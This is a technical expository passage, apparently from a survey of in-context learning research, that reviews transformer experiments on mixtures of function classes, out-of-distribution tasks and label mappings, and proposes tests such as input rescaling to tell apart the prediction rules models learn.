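In the experiments on finite lists and spherical caps, each model trained on only one kind of function. Language models train on text with many kinds of task, so they must also identify which kind a prompt contains. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studied a small version of this problem by training transformers on mixtures of function classes.

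### Choosing among familiar functions

They used the same architecture as Garg and colleagues and about a billion training prompts. In one mixture, half the prompts used dense linear functions, with nonzero weights on all 20 inputs, and half used sparse ones, with only two nonzero weights. The best methods for the two classes differ. After 16 noiseless examples of a dense function, OLS still has an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. But a sparse function uses one of only 190 possible pairs of inputs, so three examples are generally enough to find the pair and its weights.

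The transformer trained on the mixture was about as accurate on each class as a transformer trained on that class alone, although it did not know the class in advance. Models trained on one class did poorly on the other, even though both classes are linear. Smaller models trained on the mixture, with 0.2 or 1.2 million parameters, were much worse on sparse functions than the one with 9.5 million.

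The transformer's choice between classes was not exactly Bayesian. If a function has four nonzero weights, no sparse function fits 16 noiseless examples, so a Bayesian predictor would rule out the sparse class and predict like the dense specialist. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the transformer's predictions instead lay between those of the two specialists.

### Combining familiar functions

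They then trained a model on linear functions and cosines of a single input and tested it on weighted sums of the two. The model handled functions from either class alone and sums in which one class dominated, but its predictions became erratic when both classes contributed substantially.

The model also failed on extreme frequencies, though it still performed well on moderately rare ones. The training cosines had an average frequency of 1, and the extreme frequencies, those below 0.01 or above 5, appeared in at most about 100 of the billion prompts. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability built into transformers.

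These failures are consistent with the span condition for linear regression. Cosines can have any frequency, so they do not form a small set of fixed features, and a few examples cannot determine an arbitrary sum of them.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is harder to reconcile with that condition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on multiples of five fixed functions (sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x), with only one function in each prompt. Sums of these functions lie in the span of the training functions, so ordinary regression on the five features would generally need only five noiseless examples to recover one. A second model trained on the same number of prompts, but with sums of sin x and sin 2x in place of sin 3x. The table gives both models' average squared errors after 31 to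 40 examples.

| Model | Single functions | Six combinations that neither model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single functions only | 0.00002 | 0.051 |
| Also trained on one combination | 0.00004 | 0.0017 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Training on one combination of functions reduced the average error on the other combinations by a factor of 30, but that error was still about 40 times the error on single functions.

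By contrast, the model that Kwon and colleagues trained on three cosines, with one cosine per prompt, had negligible error on mixtures. The other model was also accurate on single functions but apparently had not learned to combine them. The experiments used different functions and do not isolate the cause of this difference. In training, choosing one function and doing regression on all of them are equally accurate once there are enough examples, as with two training subspaces.

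Compositions, in which the output of one function is the input of another, remained difficult. Training on four compositions reduced the average error by only half, from 0.033 to 0.016. Random guessing had an error of 0.063.

The results for products are harder to interpret. The product of sin x and cos x equals half of sin 2x, which is one of the training functions. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the model trained on single functions has an error of 0.027 on this product and 0.00002 on sin 2x. The functions they tested may therefore differ from the ones they describe.

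### Functions of a new kind

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested transformers on function classes they had not been trained on. They trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of squared inputs) and small neural networks, all with 20 inputs, then tested each model on all three classes with up to 100 examples. On an unfamiliar class, a transformer's error approached the error obtained by using gradient descent to fit a function from its training class to the prompt.

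For example, the transformer trained on linear functions made predictions for quadratic functions much as a linear model would. These predictions are of little use because, with Gaussian inputs, the squares are uncorrelated with the inputs, and the best linear prediction is zero.

Similar errors on long prompts are only weak evidence that two methods are the same, since every good linear method approaches the same limit. The shape of the error curve is more informative. On unfamiliar classes, the errors of the models trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked at 20 examples. The part of the labels that such a model cannot fit acts like noise, so the peak resembles the one OLS has with noisy labels. The models had probably learned something close to least squares on their own features.

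Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of linear task vectors in training, up to a million, did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks. This result is compatible with the findings of Raventós and colleagues, who tested their models only on new linear tasks, although Wang and colleagues say it refutes those findings.

They also trained one model on all three classes and tested it on four new kinds of function, such as cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic ones. On each kind, it did about as well as the best of the three models trained on a single class. They conclude that the model selects the training class with the lowest error on the prompt. However, the model trained only on neural networks was the best of the three on all four kinds, so a model that always treated unfamiliar functions as neural networks would have given the same results.

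To support the idea of selection, Wang and colleagues analyse the Bayes-optimal predictor for training tasks that form several clusters, each with its own typical inputs and task vector. The predictor gives a cluster more weight when its typical inputs are closer to the prompt's inputs or its task vector better fits the prompt's labels.

Wang and colleagues' proof of the second part assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of every matrix x_i x_iᵀ is at least 1. With two or more input dimensions, such a matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero, so the theorem as stated does not apply. A Bayesian predictor would still generally give more weight to tasks that fit the prompt better, as in the earlier example with two task vectors, but this does not show that a transformer does the same.

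### New mappings in language prompts

Wang and colleagues summarise three studies that suggest language models can learn new mappings from a prompt. Pan (2023) found that models classify text better than chance when meaningless words replace the usual labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) found that models can identify who wrote private messages that were absent from their training data, so the models must learn the link between writing style and author from the prompt. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) found that large models can learn various linear and nonlinear functions from numerical examples.

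Wang and colleagues reply that these tasks may be new instances of familiar kinds. The training text could include other authorship problems, or statistical data generated by similar functions. The same distinction exists in regression, where a model may handle any new linear function but no quadratic one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) also distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training. Wang and colleagues' reply is plausible but hard to test, because a large enough corpus might contain something similar to almost any task.

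Their explanation for meaningless labels is more specific. If "foo" replaces "positive" in a prompt about film reviews, a model can judge the sentiment as usual, find an example with the same sentiment and copy its label.

They trained GPT-2 models on an artificial version of this task. A hidden linear function sorted the inputs into groups, and each group had an arbitrary vector as its label. Models trained on a wider range of labels became better at using new ones. But when a quadratic function sorted the inputs, the models failed even though the right label was in the prompt. Models can therefore succeed with new labels without learning a new way of sorting inputs. The experiment does not show that large language models do the same.

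Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, on a mapping that its training data were unlikely to contain. Each example paired a word with one of ten label words. A random linear function determined the label from 30 coordinates of the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. Even with about 1,000 examples, accuracy stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The model did much better when the prompt repeated ten word-label pairs, so it was able to read the format and copy labels.

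Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the novelty of the mapping, but the task is also very difficult. Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and nothing in the prompt indicates that only 30 matter. One thousand examples are too few for ordinary regression on the full embeddings to determine the weights. To show that the task is learnable, they trained a GPT-2 model on a similar task, and it succeeded. But its embeddings had only 20 coordinates, so this control does not separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

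In another test, the labels were ordinary answers spelled backwards. When the task was to give opposites, the correct response to "hot" was "dloc". Llama-3-8B was more likely to reverse the query and answer "toh", which Wang and colleagues consider the more common operation. This result fits their account, but the test also depends on spelling, which is difficult for models that process text in pieces of several letters.

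Their evidence for selection in language is more direct. They used sentences that a model could classify by sentiment, topic or location, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings. As the number of examples increased, the model's answers followed the criterion used in the prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether practice with some combinations of skills helps language models learn others from examples. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-2 on requests that need a single software tool and another on a mixture that also included requests for several tools. The multi-tool test requests used combinations that neither version had practised. Accuracy on them was:

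| Fine-tuning data | No examples in the prompt | 16 multi-tool examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single-tool requests | 24.1 per cent | 26.3 per cent |
| Single-tool and multi-tool requests | 29.0 per cent | 32.0 per cent |

Most of the advantage of mixed training was already present without examples. It increased the benefit from in-context examples by only 0.8 percentage points.

A translation experiment gives cleaner evidence because Zhang, Wang and colleagues knew what the training data contained, having trained the models from scratch on English and German text. They then trained one model to translate German into English, and another to translate mixed English-German sentences into German. They tested both on translating mixed sentences into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Examples in the prompt raised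 the first model's score from 33.3 to 34.7 and the second's from 35.7 to 37.7. Training on mixed sentences thus helped with a new target language, but again most of this benefit was present without examples in the prompt.

The language models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters and use designs from 2023 or 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about larger, more recent models. The 2025 model in Hill and colleagues' Caesar-cipher test was also small.

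### Obstacles to applying the regression theory

The regression formulas require the covariance of the training inputs, the covariance of the training tasks and the length of the training prompts. Outsiders rarely know a language model's training data, and even someone with the full corpus would have to decide which passages count as examples of the same task. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that it is less clear in natural language what corresponds to a function class, a training mixture or a combination of two functions.

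Researchers also have no agreed measure of how similar two language tasks are. Principal angles and alignment measures require task vectors, and tasks such as translation or summarisation have no standard ones. Two tasks can look similar to a person but require different operations from a model.

Language models are also trained differently from the models in regression theory, mostly to predict ordinary text rather than labels in structured prompts. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) add that language prompts may contain only an instruction and no labelled examples. They also cite evidence that replacing correct labels with random ones often has little effect on performance. In such cases, the examples probably help the model recognise a familiar task rather than teach it a new mapping.

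Exact formulas for the trained weights exist mainly for one layer of linear attention, but language models have many layers. Developers also train language models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, which can change what the models learn from prompts. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 to predict function values, the model could learn new combinations of functions from examples only if the fine-tuning data had included a few combinations.

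Liu and Zhou offer a theory that does not need labelled prompts. They treat in-context learning as domain generalisation, which means learning from many related data distributions in order to predict on new ones. Each context is a distribution of inputs, the prompt is an unlabelled sample from it, and the model has to learn which function goes with which context. With K training contexts and K³ samples from each, they prove that the expected squared error is at most of order

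K^(−ξ/(2ξ + γ/(γ−1))),

up to logarithmic factors. The number γ > 1 limits how much the contexts can differ from a reference Gaussian, and smaller values allow larger differences. The number ξ can be larger when fewer input directions matter for attention. With ξ = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent is −1/4, so reducing the bound by a factor of ten requires 10,000 times as many contexts.

This theorem assumes that test contexts come from the same distribution as training contexts, so it covers new contexts but not kinds of context that the training distribution never produces. It also assumes that the correct function belongs to a particular mathematical class and that training finds the weights with the lowest error in a restricted set. It does not show that gradient descent would find those weights.

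### Why held-out scores do not identify the rule

Several rules can give the same score on new prompts from the training distribution but make different predictions on other prompts. Suppose the inputs are isotropic in 20 dimensions, the training tasks lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the labels have no noise and each prompt has 40 examples. A transformer with no error on new tasks from the subspace may have learned OLS in all 20 directions or regression in only the ten training directions. Both rules give the right answer on every such prompt, so testing on more of them can't show which rule the transformer learned.

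The table compares these rules with the rule a single layer of linear attention would learn from the same training data. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Test prompts | OLS in all directions | Regression in the subspace | One layer of linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, 40 examples | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited examples | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited examples, inputs doubled | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
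| Unlimited examples, task at right angles to the subspace | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary score rules out one layer of linear attention, but on long prompts only the last test separates the two regression rules. Regression in the subspace is exact from 10 examples and OLS only from 20, so shorter prompts would also separate them without any shift in the tasks, though a single average score can hide the difference.

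Some differences between prediction rules are practically impossible to find with ordinary prompts of any length. For example, a rule could follow OLS unless the average squared input coordinate exceeds 2, and then predict zero. For 40 isotropic training inputs, the probability that the average exceeds 2 is below 10⁻⁵³. Multiplying the inputs by 2 raises the average to about 4, so the rule then fails almost every time.

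This rule is artificial, but trained transformers can have similar thresholds. The GPT-2 models tested by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett did well on prompts up to the training length but suddenly got worse on longer ones, a drop that tests within the training length would not have revealed.

### Tests that separate the rules

**Rescaled inputs.** The simplest version multiplies every input by c, including the query, and leaves the labels unchanged. With enough noiseless examples, OLS divides its weights by c and gives the same prediction as before. One layer of linear attention multiplies its prediction by c². This comparison requires only checking whether the prediction changed, not knowing the right answer.

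A test for a language model could use examples that relate two measurements of an object to its price, then repeat them with all lengths converted from metres to centimetres. Least squares would predict the same price in either unit, so if the model's prediction changes, it is not simply doing least squares on the numbers. The change might also come from trouble reading longer numbers or from prior knowledge about objects of that size, so the test should give the measurements neutral names and use several scales.

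A model whose prediction stays the same when all the inputs are scaled equally could still be using a nearest-neighbour method, because the scaling does not change which example is closest. Rescaling only one input coordinate can distinguish such methods from OLS. For example, given (3, 0) → 6 and (0, 2) → −2, the nearest example to the query (3, 2) has the label 6, while OLS predicts 4. If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten in the examples and the query, the query becomes (3, 20) and the nearest example has the label −2, but OLS still predicts 4.

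In regression, a researcher can withhold some directions from training and then test the model on them, as Hill and colleagues did. The size of the withheld region should vary, because experiments by Goddard and colleagues show that a model may generalize beyond a wide range of training tasks but not a narrow one.

For a language model, this test is conclusive only if the training data are known, as in the translation experiment. A randomly generated mapping is certain to be new, but the model may have trained on others of the same kind. Failure on such a mapping is also ambiguous unless a control task has the same length, vocabulary and number of relevant features. Internal measures such as the spectral signature could help show whether a prompt is unfamiliar, but they do not identify the rule.

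A related test checks whether a model can combine criteria or only choose between them. Suppose a prompt labels sentences A if they are either positive and about Asia or negative and about Europe, and B otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, a rule based on sentiment or location alone is right only half the time. High accuracy would therefore show that the model uses both criteria, but not that it learned the combination from the prompt. It could have been trained on similar two-part rules, or it could copy the label of an example that matches on both criteria.

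Adding examples to the prompt reduces sampling error, so any error that remains on very long prompts comes from the rule itself. The level where the error settles therefore measures the rule's own error, whereas a score at one length can also include sampling error.

This test is easy to run on language models, but the results are harder to interpret. Accuracy might level off because the model cannot represent the task, uses few of the examples, or was given inconsistent labels. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the length of the prompt rather than the number of examples. Adding irrelevant text to shorter prompts can separate the two, provided that the content of that text does not affect accuracy.

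For numerical prompts, adding label noise makes the curve more informative. A peak in error when the number of examples equals the number of inputs would be strong evidence of something like least squares. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty has no peak there, so the absence of one would not rule out regression. Most language tasks have no known number of inputs in this sense, so the test does not apply to them.
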